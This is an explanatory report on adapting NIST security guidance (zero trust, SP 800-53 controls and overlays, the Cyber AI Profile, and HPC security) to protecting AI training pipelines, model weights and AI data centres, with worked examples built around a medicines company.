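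"Zero Trust Architecture" (NIST SP 800-207) compares the older design to an airport, where passengers and staff mix freely once they have passed security. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, so that access to one doesn't bring access to another. The system also keeps reassessing a connection after it has begun.

Three components handle a request. A policy enforcement point in front of the resource opens, monitors and closes connections to it. The policy engine decides whether to grant access and logs the decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by issuing any credential needed for the session and instructing the enforcement point. These components communicate over a channel logically separate from the one that carries ordinary data.

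The policy engine decides whether to grant access using a trust algorithm, which either requires the subject to meet every criterion on a list or computes a score from several kinds of evidence, such as the strength of the login and the state of the device. In the simplest version, the score is *C* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where each *x* is a piece of evidence and each *w* its weight, and the engine grants access if *C* exceeds a threshold for that resource. A score adapts more easily to changing circumstances, but it can let strong evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another. Criteria therefore seem safer for protecting model weights, which a thief needs to copy only once.

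An algorithm can also evaluate each request separately or take the subject's recent behaviour into account. Rose and colleagues prefer the second, contextual kind where an organization's equipment allows it. In their example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If she opens more than 100, a contextual algorithm may raise an alert, while one that evaluates each request separately may not flag any of them. Rose and colleagues also warn against giving people privileges simply because they fit a role.

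Zero trust reduces the danger from insiders and stolen credentials but does not remove it. Anyone who can configure the policy engine can change its rules or break them by mistake, so Rose and colleagues want every change logged and audited. They also say the principles don't apply directly to anonymous public services, because an organization can't control strangers' devices. A chatbot that needs no login is such a service, although the machines behind it can still follow zero trust when they communicate with each other.

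### Identities for programs

In an AI service, many requests come from other programs. A customer's question may pass through a gateway, a safety filter and a model server, each calling the next. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (SP 800-207A; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) describes how to apply zero trust to such applications.

An older access rule might let one range of network addresses call another. Cloud software often moves between machines for speed or reliability, so such rules need constant correction, and readers can hardly tell what they are for. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend giving each service a cryptographic identity that moves with it. One scheme, SPIFFE, gives a program a unique name in a document that other programs can verify, usually a digital certificate. Two services check each other's certificates when they connect.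 A small program called a sidecar proxy runs beside each service, intercepts its traffic and enforces the rules, so developers needn't build enforcement into every program.

A sample rule in the NIST guidance lets Service 1 call Service 2 through one port, only to fetch information and only from the path "/public". An AI company could write a similar rule to let a monitoring program fetch a training run's progress from a server that also stores the model weights, without letting the program download the weights.

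Ideally the services would authenticate each other at every request. Chandramouli and Butcher judge that this would slow responses too much, so they settle for authentication at each connection and limit how long a connection can last, sometimes to between 15 and 30 minutes. Someone who steals a service's credentials may therefore have some time to use them.

The user behind a request needs authorization too. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program may read every patient's record. If the system checks only the program's identity, any clerk who uses it can reach all those records. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore want the system to check, as part of each service request, that the user may act on the particular resource.

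Chandramouli and Butcher would keep network rules, because some regulations and industry standards still require them and a request's location helps in judging risk. Identity rules can catch traffic that a loose network rule lets through. Many organizations don't know which of their services need to call which, so Chandramouli and Butcher suggest recording current calls and writing rules from the record. Someone still has to review the record, because it may include calls that nobody should have allowed.

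### Fine-tuning a model on a rented cluster

The medicines company wants its unpublished model to give better answers about children's doses. It rents 64 virtual machines with accelerators for two weeks and fine-tunes the model on licensed patient records. SP 800-210 has no such case, but a policy in its style might look like this:

| Subject | Raw data | Checkpoints | Final weights | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
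| Data engineer | read, write | – | – | read data-loading entries |
| Training job | read | read, write | – | append |
| Evaluator | – | read | publish | read |
| Provider administrator | – | – | – | read machine logs |

The company stores its starting model as the first checkpoint. The evaluator can publish a checkpoint to the folder of final weights but cannot alter it. She tests it on questions from a separate collection, so she does not need the patient records. To "append" is to add entries without changing earlier ones, which prevents a hijacked training job from erasing its traces. The provider's administrator can start, stop and replace machines and read the logs about their condition, but cannot access the company's files.

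The infrastructure also needs rules. The 64 machines may exchange data with each other only during the run, and none may write to the hypervisor. When the lease ends, the provider should wipe the memory and delete any saved images.

For checkpoints, the company replaces the training job's simple entry with an attribute-based rule. The value of *f*(*s*, *op*, *o*, *e*) is "permit" if all of these conditions hold:

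- type(*s*) = training job, and type(*o*) = checkpoint
- *op* is read or write
- run(*s*) = run(*o*)
- software(*s*) is on the approved list
- start(run(*s*)) ≤ time(*e*) ≤ end(run(*s*))

A separate rule covers the evaluator, and the system refuses any request that no rule permits.

On the fourth night, at 02:10, the job for run 17 tries to save a new checkpoint:

1. A gateway in front of the storage system, which is the enforcement point, receives the request. It verifies the job's certificate, which identifies the job as belonging to run 17.
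2. The gateway sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
3. The engine looks up the attributes. The subject is a training job, the operation is a write, and the destination is a checkpoint folder labelled run 17. The software is on the approved list, and the run has ten days left. The engine logs a "permit".
4. The policy administrator issues a credential for the session and instructs the gateway to open the connection. The job saves its file.

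That same night, another team's job, run 18, tries to read run 17's latest checkpoint. Its certificate is valid, its software is on the list and its own run is in progress. A role-based policy would allow the request, because both programs have the training-job role and that role may read checkpoints. The attribute-based rule does not allow it, because run(*s*) is 18 and run(*o*) is 17, so the engine logs a "deny" and the gateway opens no connection. If run 18 was supposed to build on that checkpoint, someone with the authority must first copy it into run 18's folder. This causes delay, so teams that often share checkpoints may want a looser rule.

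The evaluator is harder to guard against because the policy allows her to read checkpoints. If she normally opens two a day and requests 40 at midnight, a contextual algorithm can require a stronger login or refuse the request. If she copies only her usual two a day, nothing looks unusual, and a thief may need only one checkpoint from late in training. The company can narrow her permission. Hu and colleagues' rules for SaaS distinguish running an application from reading its data, and an evaluator who only needs answers to test questions could run the checkpoint without having access to the file.

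The row of dashes for the provider's administrator is the weakest part of the policy. An administrator who controls the hypervisor may be able to read a virtual machine's memory without sending a request to the company's gateway, so the policy engine has no chance to refuse. Rose and colleagues' design requires all access to a resource to pass through an enforcement point, and the company cannot guarantee this on the provider's computers. It has to rely on its contract, the provider's own controls, or hardware that shields memory from the machine's operator.

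### Gaps in SP 800-210

Soon after SP 800-210 came out, Route Fifty's *The new complexities of cloud access control* carried an interview with Ben Johnson, chief technology officer of the cloud security company Obsidian Security. He called the document a good foundation but "not very prescriptive", because readers would not learn from it which settings to change in Amazon's or Microsoft's products. His company sells help with that problem, but the observation is fair. The medicines company would learn from the document that saved images need protection, but would still have to find out where its provider keeps them.

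Hu and colleagues deliberately set aside deployment models, trust and risk management, because these depend on each organization's needs. They therefore give the same advice for a cluster shared by strangers as for one reserved for a single developer, although a malicious tenant is a much greater danger in the shared cluster. They assume that organizations sharing data already trust each other's identities and attributes. Without risk management, they have no basis for ranking the safeguards, so a company with a small budget has to decide for itself whether to start with the hypervisor or the logs.

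An appendix to SP 800-210 matches each piece of advice to the access-control section of Revision 4 of the SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST released Revision 5 in September 2020, two months after SP 800-210, an overhaul described in Biometric Update's *Major update to keystone NIST data security and privacy document*. It updated the catalogue again in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security*. The matching is also inconsistent, since Hu and colleagues list least privilege for some of their SaaS advice but not for hypervisors, even though reserving the hypervisor for authorized administrators is a clear example of it.

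NIST does not seem to have revised SP 800-210 since Hu and colleagues issued the final text in July 2020, following a draft that April. As of May 2026, NIST's publication history showed nothing later. NIST has put newer work on cloud access into separate documents, such as the IR 8587 draft on tokens, which was open for comment until January 30, 2026, according to *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*.

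SP 800-210 is most dated in describing a computer as a set of virtual machines on a hypervisor. It discusses processor caches and shared memory but not accelerators, which have their own memory and hold the weights during training. Providers also rent out whole physical machines, and much of the IaaS advice does not apply to such a machine if it has no hypervisor. Nor does SP 800-210 discuss AI agents. Its rules are written for subjects whose tasks are known in advance, whereas an agent may choose its own steps as it works.

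## Controls, baselines and overlays: adapting NIST's catalogue to AI

SP 800-210 gives advice on access rules, but an auditor of a federal system works mainly from the SP 800-53 catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The catalogue lists safeguards, which NIST calls controls, and these may be technical measures, office procedures or locked doors. NIST wrote it for almost any kind of computer, from phones to weapons systems, and has been trying to adapt it to AI since 2025.

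### The parts of a control

The catalogue has 20 families of controls, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control and SR for supply chain risk management. AC-6, on least privilege, is the sixth control in its family. NIST numbered the controls in the order it added them, not by importance.

NIST illustrates the format of its controls with AU-4, which requires an organization to set aside enough storage for audit logs to meet its own log-retention rules. Those rules appear as a bracketed blank, which NIST calls an organization-defined parameter. In some controls the organization can put anything in the blank (an assignment), and in others it chooses from a list (a selection). A discussion of the control's purpose, a list of related controls and any references follow the control.

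AU-4 also has one control enhancement, AU-4(1), under which the organization regularly moves its logs to a separate system. An enhancement adds to a control or strengthens it, and an organization that adopts one must adopt the base control too.

The blanks make the catalogue flexible, but two organizations can comply with the same control and end up with very different protection. Suppose an AI developer decides to keep logs for 90 days and buys enough storage for that. If it discovers that someone copied its weights six months earlier, it no longer has the records that might show who did it, even though it complied with AU-4.

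### Baselines and tailoring

NIST does not expect an organization to adopt every control. SP 800-53B, a companion to the catalogue, offers three baselines, or standard starting sets, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An agency rates separately how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and the worst of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system:

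impact = max(*C*, *I*, *A*)

NIST takes the maximum because a failure in one respect usually affects the others in the end.

Suppose the medicines company runs its model for a federal health agency. A leak of patients' questions would do serious harm, so the company rates confidentiality as moderate. Someone could die if a tampered model gave the wrong dose, so integrity is high. Pharmacists could look up doses elsewhere during an outage, so availability is low. The system is therefore high-impact, and the company starts from the high baseline.

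The organization then tailors that baseline to its circumstances. It can inherit some controls from its cloud provider, such as the guards at the data centre, leave out controls for technology it does not use, and replace a control it cannot carry out with one that gives comparable protection. It might also drop the requirement for a second processing site, which serves only availability, if a risk assessment supports this. It fills in the values that the controls leave blank, adds controls for threats the baseline does not cover, and writes more exact instructions where the catalogue is too general. It has to record a reason for every control it drops and get a responsible official's approval.

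SP 800-53B states that the baselines do not address insiders or "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time. Organizations that face either will probably need further controls. Developers of the most capable models presumably face both, so even the high baseline is only a starting point for protecting their weights. RAND and others have proposed separate control sets for that purpose.

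An overlay is a set of tailoring decisions that a group makes once for many organizations with similar systems. It can add, change or remove controls and fill in values that the controls leave open. Any group can write one, and NIST has one for high-performance computing.

### Least privilege when the object is a set of weights

AC-6 requires least privilege for users and for programs acting on their behalf. It is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one.

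AC-6 is fairly easy to interpret for a personnel database. A clerk who handles the sales department's pay needs only that department's records, so the organization can withhold the rest. Model weights are harder to divide, because the serving program normally needs the whole set for as long as the service runs. AC-6 therefore has the same limit as the medicines company's policy and cannot keep the files from whoever controls that program. To stop the program from sending the weights elsewhere, the organization also needs AC-4, which governs where information may travel rather than who may access it.

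AC-6 has ten enhancements, and several also need reinterpreting for AI. The interpretations in the third column of the table do not come from NIST.

| Enhancement | Ordinary meaning | When the object is a set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6(1), security functions | Only named people or roles may use security functions and see information such as firewall rules and cryptographic keys | If a model screens requests for danger, its weights probably count as security information, because changing them changes what it blocks |
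| AC-6(4), separate domains | Virtual machines or similar barriers allow finer permissions | An evaluator can question a model on a machine that does not let her copy its files |
| AC-6(7), review of privileges | The organization checks at a set interval whether people still need their access | An annual review is too slow for a two-week training run, and the end of each run is a better time |
| AC-6(8), privileges of software | Listed software must not have more privileges than the person running it | A model server has to read weights that its customers may not read |
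| AC-6(9), logging | The system logs each use of a privileged function | NIST's examples do not include reading a model file, so the organization has to add it |

The effect of AC-6(8) depends on which software it covers, which NIST leaves blank. For cloud services that want federal customers, FedRAMP's *Access Control* fills the blank with any software except what the provider has explicitly documented. A model server would presumably need to be a documented exception, as would many ordinary web services that look things up on a user's behalf. The enhancement would then do little to protect the weights, though the documentation would at least identify which programs can read them.

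### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST took up the idea of AI overlays after participants in its first workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, in April 2025, gave feedback that led it to plan more practical guidelines, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The concept paper that NIST (2025) released on August 14, 2025 proposes five uses of AI to cover:

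- Generative AI: staff use a language model for internal work such as summarizing documents, on the organization's own machines or a supplier's. The model may also look things up in company files or on the web.
- Predictive AI: a model forecasts from past data, for example to decide on loans or sort job applications.
- A single AI agent.
- Several agents that coordinate their work.
- AI developers: NIST would match its controls to practices it already recommends for building models, including those in SP 800-218A.

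The project's leaders, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), explained their method in a webinar that September, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*. They start from a particular use of AI, assess the risks specific to it, choose and tailor controls to address those risks, and then look for gaps in the organization's existing practices. For model poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model, their illustrative list includes AC-6, control of configuration changes, integrity checks and supply chain controls.

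Only the overlay for predictive AI has got further than this. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline for it, covering the use and fine-tuning of predictive models. In its two example workflows, one model uses sensor data to predict when machinery will fail, and another screens job applicants' résumés and predicts which candidates will succeed. Either model may run on the organization's own machines or on a third party's.

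The outline works through 11 sample controls and enhancements and proposes 48 more. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six would be added to it. NIST rewrote the discussion for all 11 but added no new requirements to the control text. It filled in a blank for only one, RA-5, which would have organizations scan for vulnerabilities when they deploy a system, after significant changes to a model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk.

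The new discussion of AC-6 would suit the medicines company. It extends least privilege to "users, services, models, and pipelines", and NIST advises organizations to consider giving each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring program its own identity. Each service account would have access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects permissions to change as a model moves from training to use. But organizations may use a discussion as they see fit, so an auditor who read only the control text might pass the company even if all its training jobs shared one account.

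Another sample control, SC-7(10), is meant to prevent information from leaving a system without permission. The outline applies it when a model is in service or under maintenance but not during training, on the assumption that theft during training may do less harm and that ordinary security methods may be able to prevent it. That may be reasonable for a firm that predicts pump failures, but it would be a poor assumption for a developer of valuable models, because a thief could take a late checkpoint instead of the finished weights. The outline is for organizations that use and fine-tune models, and developers would get a separate volume, so the assumption need not apply to them.

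### The moderate baseline as a starting point

The outline assumes that an AI system has moderate impact and that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. An overlay would then list only what AI adds. It could include an enhancement without its base control, which the organization should already have.

This keeps the overlay short, but it leaves a lot of work to anyone who has never used SP 800-53. A company of 20 people that screens résumés with a hosted model would first have to put the whole moderate baseline in place. NIST assumes in its baselines that an organization has the staff and money to carry them out, and it concedes in SP 800-53B that small businesses may not.

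The assumption can also be too low, as it is for the medicines company's high-impact system. One proposal for AI data centres would start from the high baseline. In the outline, NIST asks reviewers for alternatives and says it intends to revisit the assumption.

### Outcomes instead of controls: the Cyber AI Profile

Overlays list safeguards, whereas the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) lists outcomes that an organization should achieve and leaves it to choose the means. These outcomes come from the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, which groups them under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile sets priorities among the outcomes for a particular situation.

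Megas and colleagues divide the subject into three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting the AI systems an organization uses, which for the medicines company includes its weights and training data. "Defend" covers using AI for security and the difficulties of doing so. The company might have a model search its access logs for unusual downloads, but that model would then need access to the logs and protection of its own. "Thwart", which matters even to an organization that uses no AI, covers withstanding attackers who use it, for example to write convincing emails that trick an engineer into giving up a password.

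The draft sets out priorities and considerations for the three areas side by side, in more than 70 pages of tables. The outcomes it covers include supply chain checks. According to *Cyber AI Profiles*, a law firm summary by Farmer and Abutouq, an organization that already examines its suppliers would also check where their data came from and whether anyone had altered it. The medicines company could do this by asking its suppliers for signed records or by collecting the papers itself. The overlay outline's 48 further proposals include a corresponding control, SR-4 on provenance, which an auditor could test.

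NIST held a second workshop on the draft on January 14, 2026. The workshop and the comment period, which ended on January 30, produced more than 1,400 comments. NIST reports that participants supported the project but wanted more about AI agents, along with worked examples and a version they could filter in a spreadsheet. Some suggested lists of an AI system's components ("AI bills of materials") to help establish its integrity. Participants also asked NIST not to make the Profile too specific, because changes in the technology would soon make the details outdated.

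Those requests are in tension because examples go out of date faster than principles. Using two sets of documents is a sensible solution if the Profile stays general and the overlays exist and contain the detail that needs frequent revision.

NIST used the first of its working sessions that spring, on April 28, to discuss clearer wording for the priorities and considerations, as it had announced beforehand (NIST, 2026). In August it published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), an official account of the January discussion. That report is final, but it only records what people discussed, and the Profile itself is still a preliminary draft.

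In early December 2026, the documents stood as follows:

| Document | Stage |
|---|---|
| SP 800-53, the catalogue | Final; latest release (5.2.0) August 2025 |
| SP 800-53B, the baselines | Final since 2020 |
| Concept paper on AI overlays | Published August 2025 |
| Annotated outline for predictive AI | Discussion draft, January 2026 |
| IR 8605 (overview and method) | Planned, no public draft |
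| IR 8605A (predictive AI) | Planned, no public draft |
| IR 8605B (generative AI) | Planned, no public draft |
| IR 8605C (AI developers) | Planned, no public draft |
| IR 8605D (single and multiple agents) | Planned, no public draft |
| IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |

In October 2026, NIST renamed COSAiS to COSIS and updated the names of the five uses on the project page, changing "AI agents" to "SI agents", for example. It published no new overlay text with the change.

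### The argument for reusing the catalogue

NIST could have written a separate security standard for AI. Its reasons for adapting SP 800-53 instead, which appear in the webinar, in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* and elsewhere on its site, amount to this argument:

1. An AI system runs on ordinary computers and networks, so its security depends heavily on theirs.
2. The controls it needs are largely the ones that any software needs.
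3. Many organizations already use SP 800-53 and have people and procedures for planning and checking its controls.
4. The catalogue is flexible enough to deal with what is different about AI.
5. Assessors can keep using SP 800-53A, NIST's existing guide to testing the controls.
6. Adapting the catalogue is therefore more manageable than starting from scratch.

AI depends on ordinary infrastructure, so someone who steals an engineer's password can copy a file of model weights much as they would copy a payroll file.

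The claim that the controls are largely the same is true of that kind of theft but less true of attacks through a model's normal inputs. In discussing malicious commands, NIST compares checking a model's inputs to detecting SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The comparison works well enough for a model that takes sensor readings but badly for a language model, because an attacker's instructions and a customer's question are both ordinary prose, and a filter has no fixed set of commands to look for.

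SP 800-53 is required for federal systems, so agencies and their contractors already have the people and procedures to apply it. NIST gives no figure for how many other organizations do. An AI company with no federal customers may have no such staff or procedures to reuse.

NIST itself has not settled whether the catalogue is flexible enough, and in the outline it asks reviewers whether AI needs controls that SP 800-53 lacks. The 11 samples suggest that NIST can cover much of what AI needs by explaining existing controls in new terms. Keeping the control text unchanged also makes audits easier to reuse, because an assessor's existing test for AC-6 still applies. But that test may not check any of the new advice. Assessors would need additional questions, such as whether each pipeline has its own identity, and some training to judge the answers. Participants in the January workshop said that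 testing AI systems was a common difficulty.

The argument seems sound for files, accounts and pipelines, which are most of what access control deals with. It is much weaker for a model's behaviour.

### Failures that nobody caused by breaking in

The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. An AI system can fail badly even when all three are protected. Suppose a company trains its résumé screener on 20 years of its own hiring decisions, and managers in those years rarely hired women. The screener marks women down, even though the data is genuine, nobody has tampered with the model, the service is always available, and the system's integrity is intact in the legal sense. The medicines model could also recommend a wrong dose because it learned the subject poorly.

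NIST replies that organizations can use the overlays alongside its AI Risk Management Framework, a separate voluntary guide to making AI trustworthy. This division of work is reasonable, because a security team is not usually the best judge of fair hiring. But an organization that has passed a security audit may be tempted to present its model as safe in a broader sense, which the audit would not support.

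NIST does not keep strictly to the division either. In the outline's new discussion of CM-4, which covers analysing the effects of changes, NIST warns that a small configuration change could introduce bias or make a predictive model less accurate. Under SA-15(1), on quality metrics, organizations would set standards for a model and not deploy it until it met them. That could catch the biased screener, depending on what the company measured. CM-4 probably would not, because the bias was there from the beginning.

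### Drafts that lag behind practice

NIST has missed both dates it set for a first overlay. It originally hoped to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter, which ended on June 30, 2026. On December 2, NIST's project page still offered only the concept paper and the outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

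The order of work makes the delay worse because predictive AI comes first and agents come last, even though agents were the subject workshop participants wanted more on.

NIST's answer is partly to work in the open. It planned to issue one use case at a time, takes comments continuously in a Slack channel, and means to revise earlier volumes as it learns from later ones. It also stresses that the overlays are optional and that organizations can borrow as much or as little as they find useful. This is some help to a security team that wants ideas now, since the team could use the January outline to write its own overlay. A buyer who wants to put a requirement in a contract will find it less useful, because a discussion draft with placeholders contains little for buyer and seller to agree on.

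The delay matters more for agents than for training pipelines. For a training pipeline, AC-6 already applies to programs acting on behalf of users, and a competent engineer could work out most of what the new discussion recommends. An organization that deploys agents has the harder problem of deciding what access is "necessary" for a program that chooses its own steps. On NIST's present schedule, even a draft overlay addressing that problem probably won't appear before 2027.

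## The AI data centre: zones, shared accelerators and firmware

NIST has an overlay for supercomputers but has not yet finished one for AI. AI data centres closely resemble supercomputers, since both link thousands of machines through very fast networks to work on one problem. In draft SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson compare the two and look for threats that advice written for supercomputers would not cover.

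Their method goes back to SP 800-223, *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), which divides a supercomputer into four zones and lists the threats to each. According to HPCwire (2023), the zones come from security techniques used at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the Defense Department.

The overlay, SP 800-234, came next. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) took 287 controls and enhancements from the moderate baseline, added one more, and gave new guidance or discussion for 60 of the 288. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) also tailors 60. NIST released it on May 4, 2026, a year after the draft (NIST, 2026). Many of the authors work for organizations that run supercomputers, such as NASA and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which may explain why they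 so often raise concerns about speed.

### One training job in four zones

The login rules in this table come from the overlay's draft, and the functions from Guo and Tomlinson.

| Zone | Function in an AI data centre | Who may log in |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Receives users, data and requests from outside | All authorized users and administrators |
| Management | Schedules jobs, configures machines, collects logs | Administrators |
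| Computing | Trains and runs models | Administrators, and users on machines assigned to their jobs |
| Data storage | Holds data, checkpoints and weights | Administrators |

Suppose the medicines company trains a new model on 1,000 accelerators for three weeks. Its engineer uses a password and a second proof of identity to log in to the access zone, the only zone directly connected to outside networks. The training data arrives through a data transfer node, a machine built for moving large files, and then goes to the storage zone. The access zone usually also contains the gateway for the public's questions, but a training job does not use that gateway.

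The engineer then requests machines from the scheduler, which runs in the management zone. She sends it a command but never logs in to that zone. The scheduler assigns machines to her job, and the management software makes sure that each has the approved operating system and settings. Administrators enter the management zone by a separate route, for example through a closely guarded relay machine called a bastion host.

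In the computing zone, the machines fetch batches of data, calculate corrections to the weights and exchange those corrections. The engineer can log in to these machines but not to those running other customers' jobs. Every hour the job sends a checkpoint to the storage zone through the storage service, because users cannot log in to the storage servers. When the run ends, the operator clears the machines for the next customer.

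The zones let an operator protect the management servers strictly without slowing the accelerators, but they are weaker barriers than the table suggests. SP 800-223 warns that, depending on the configuration, someone with full administrative rights on one computing machine may have them on every machine in the system.

The overlay also fits poorly with zero trust. Its draft allows a user who has logged in with two proofs of identity to move between machines without repeating the second. According to the draft, operators often set the time before a user must log in again to "infinity", because an interruption can ruin a long job. Guo and Tomlinson recommend continuous authentication of every user, device and workflow, but do not explain how to combine this with a three-week job. One option is to give the job its own identity and renew its credentials automatically, as Chandramouli and Butcher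 recommend for cloud services, so that nobody has to log in again while it runs.

### Direct memory access, object storage and distant sites

An AI data centre packs many accelerators into each machine and each rack, and they communicate constantly during training. In the simplest arrangement, each of *N* accelerators holds a copy of the model and computes a correction *g* from its own share of the data. All of them then apply the average:

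*ḡ* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

They repeat this at every step, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Operators therefore use remote direct memory access, in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without the operating system handling each transfer. This traffic may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and lose its protections. A gateway that checked every transfer, as zero trust would require, would reintroduce the delay that remote direct memory access is meant to avoid.

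NIST's main defence is network separation. SP 800-223 strongly recommends several physical networks, each connected only to the machines that need it. The overlay's draft accepts a private network as a substitute for encrypting internal traffic, which it says may not be practical yet. A private network keeps outsiders away from the traffic but does little about a compromised machine already in the job.

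AI data centres also store data differently from supercomputers. Supercomputers mainly use parallel file systems, which spread files over many disks for speed. The connecting machines usually enforce the access rules themselves, so a rogue machine that connects can control all the data. AI data centres keep most of their raw data in object storage, which has no folders and only two basic operations, PUT to store an object and GET to retrieve it. A storage service that receives every request can check each one, which suits zero trust better. But a stolen credential with broad GET rights could still expose the whole collection, and many AI data centres also run parallel file systems.

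The largest training runs can need more power and cooling than one site has. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train a model together. Attackers may try to intercept or alter the traffic on such links. The overlay's argument for leaving internal traffic unencrypted is much weaker for these links, because a cable between cities is harder to guard than one inside a locked building. An operator that can't encrypt everything should probably start with them.

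### Several customers on the same machines

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared AI data centres. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to protect the data centre's machines from both groups' software. Naming these three parties improves on the 2011 cloud definition, which had no separate role for the model's owner, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for what.

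The simplest risk is leftover data in an accelerator's memory. The overlay's addition to SC-4, the control on information in shared resources, would have operators clear that memory before giving the accelerator to another user. SP 800-223 also suggests resetting the accelerators, restarting the machine, checking its firmware and removing the machine from service if it seems unhealthy.

All this takes time that the operator could otherwise sell. If clearing a machine takes *c* minutes and a job lasts *t* minutes, the share of time lost is *c* / (*t* + *c*). If clearing takes ten minutes, a two-hour job loses about 8% of the machine's time, while a three-week run loses about 0.03%. Thorough clearing is therefore easy to justify for large training runs and much harder to justify for short jobs, which also bring the most changes of customer.

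Clearing memory between jobs does not protect customers who use parts of one accelerator at the same time. An attacker who escapes from a container or virtual machine can reach the host machine or another customer's memory. SP 800-223 advises operators to give each container only the files, network connections and system calls it needs, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. An escape could be very serious if administrative rights on one machine extend to the rest of the system.

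A side-channel attacker can infer another tenant's secrets without breaking out of its own isolated environment, by observing effects of that tenant's work such as how long operations take or how much power they use. Guo and Tomlinson list side channels among the threats but offer no specific remedy for accelerators. Renting whole machines would keep other tenants off the same chip, at a higher price. According to the overlay's draft, a supercomputer shared by several tenants may need its own overlay, so operators of shared AI data centres can't assume that the existing one is enough.

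### Management controllers and firmware

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It lets an administrator remotely restart the server, read its temperature or install firmware, even when the main operating system has crashed. Firmware is the low-level software built into a device. The firmware that starts a server and loads its operating system usually follows a standard called UEFI.

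An attacker who controls the BMC can change how the machine starts. Malicious UEFI firmware runs before the operating system, so security software may never detect it, and it can survive a reinstalled system or a new disk. Guo and Tomlinson identify two routes to such an attack. An attacker can go through the BMC, or rent a whole physical machine and use full access to the server to alter its firmware. The next customer could then receive a machine that an earlier customer still controls, even though its memory is empty and its system freshly installed. Exclusive use of a machine therefore protects a customer only from its present neighbours.

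Operators can put the BMCs on a management network that only authorized administrators can reach, and check firmware between customers. A hardware root of trust, a component that an attacker should not be able to alter, is a stronger defence. It verifies the first piece of firmware, which verifies the next piece of software, and so on up to the operating system. Startup stops if any piece is not an approved version. Guo and Tomlinson consider this effective against UEFI attacks, but it doesn't protect against flaws in an approved version, so operators still need to install updates promptly. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend confidential computing, which is meant to keep data in use hidden even from the operator.

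A customer can inspect little of this itself. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops data centre hardware, has written security expectations for devices, called S.O.L.I.D., which require a root of trust to withstand side channels and fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to make it err. Separate S.A.F.E. reviews check real products, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. Reviewers can record why a device that misses a requirement is still secure instead of automatically failing it, so a buyer has to read the review.

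### Wrong results that raise no error

Silent data corruption needs no attacker, because many defective chips pass their factory tests, according to Guo and Tomlinson.

If one of *N* accelerators sends a correction that is wrong by *e*, the average is wrong by only *e* / *N*, so averaging hides small errors but not very large ones. AI chips often store numbers in 16 bits or fewer, and some of those bits set the number's scale. In one common 16-bit format, changing the highest scale bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Even averaged over 1,000 accelerators, that error shifts the result by about 33, and every copy of the model receives it. A check for implausibly large values would catch this error but miss a chip that is often slightly wrong.

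Guo and Tomlinson cite Google, which combines software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. Repeating every calculation on a second chip would catch many errors but halve the capacity, so an operator would probably repeat only a sample. They also describe "dynamic replay", in which the machines recompute only the part of a training step that a fault has spoiled. This saves time after a crash, but the fault must first be detected, and silent corruption produces no error signal.

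Attackers can also change bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value. Guo and Tomlinson cite researchers who used this attack on an accelerator's memory and made models much less accurate. A service could detect such a change by comparing its weights in memory with a stored fingerprint. This check does not work during training, when the weights are supposed to change at every step.

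### What operators say about speed

In SP 800-223, Guo and colleagues report that supercomputer users may value security only if it doesn't slow their work much. The overlay's draft makes many concessions to this:

- Firewalls can slow large data transfers, so operators may inspect a copy of the traffic and let the original through.
- Scanning shared storage for malware may be infeasible. One petabyte would take about 28 hours at 10 gigabytes a second, and the scan would compete with the jobs for access to the disks.
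- A long job may outlast the deadline for installing a security update. For AI training, the operator could save a checkpoint, update the machines and resume.
- Logging everything can slow the system, so operators should give priority to the management zone, followed by the access zone. Storage and computing come last.

The order for logging makes sense for many scientific systems, but a company worried about its weights has good reason to log storage access in detail. Guo and Tomlinson themselves want AI data centres to keep a history of who used each model and dataset.

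Neither SP 800-223 nor the draft overlay measures how much these safeguards would slow computing. SP 800-223 advises operators to test each tool and decide whether the slowdown is acceptable. Until operators publish such tests, it is hard to tell whether a given concession to speed is necessary or only convenient.

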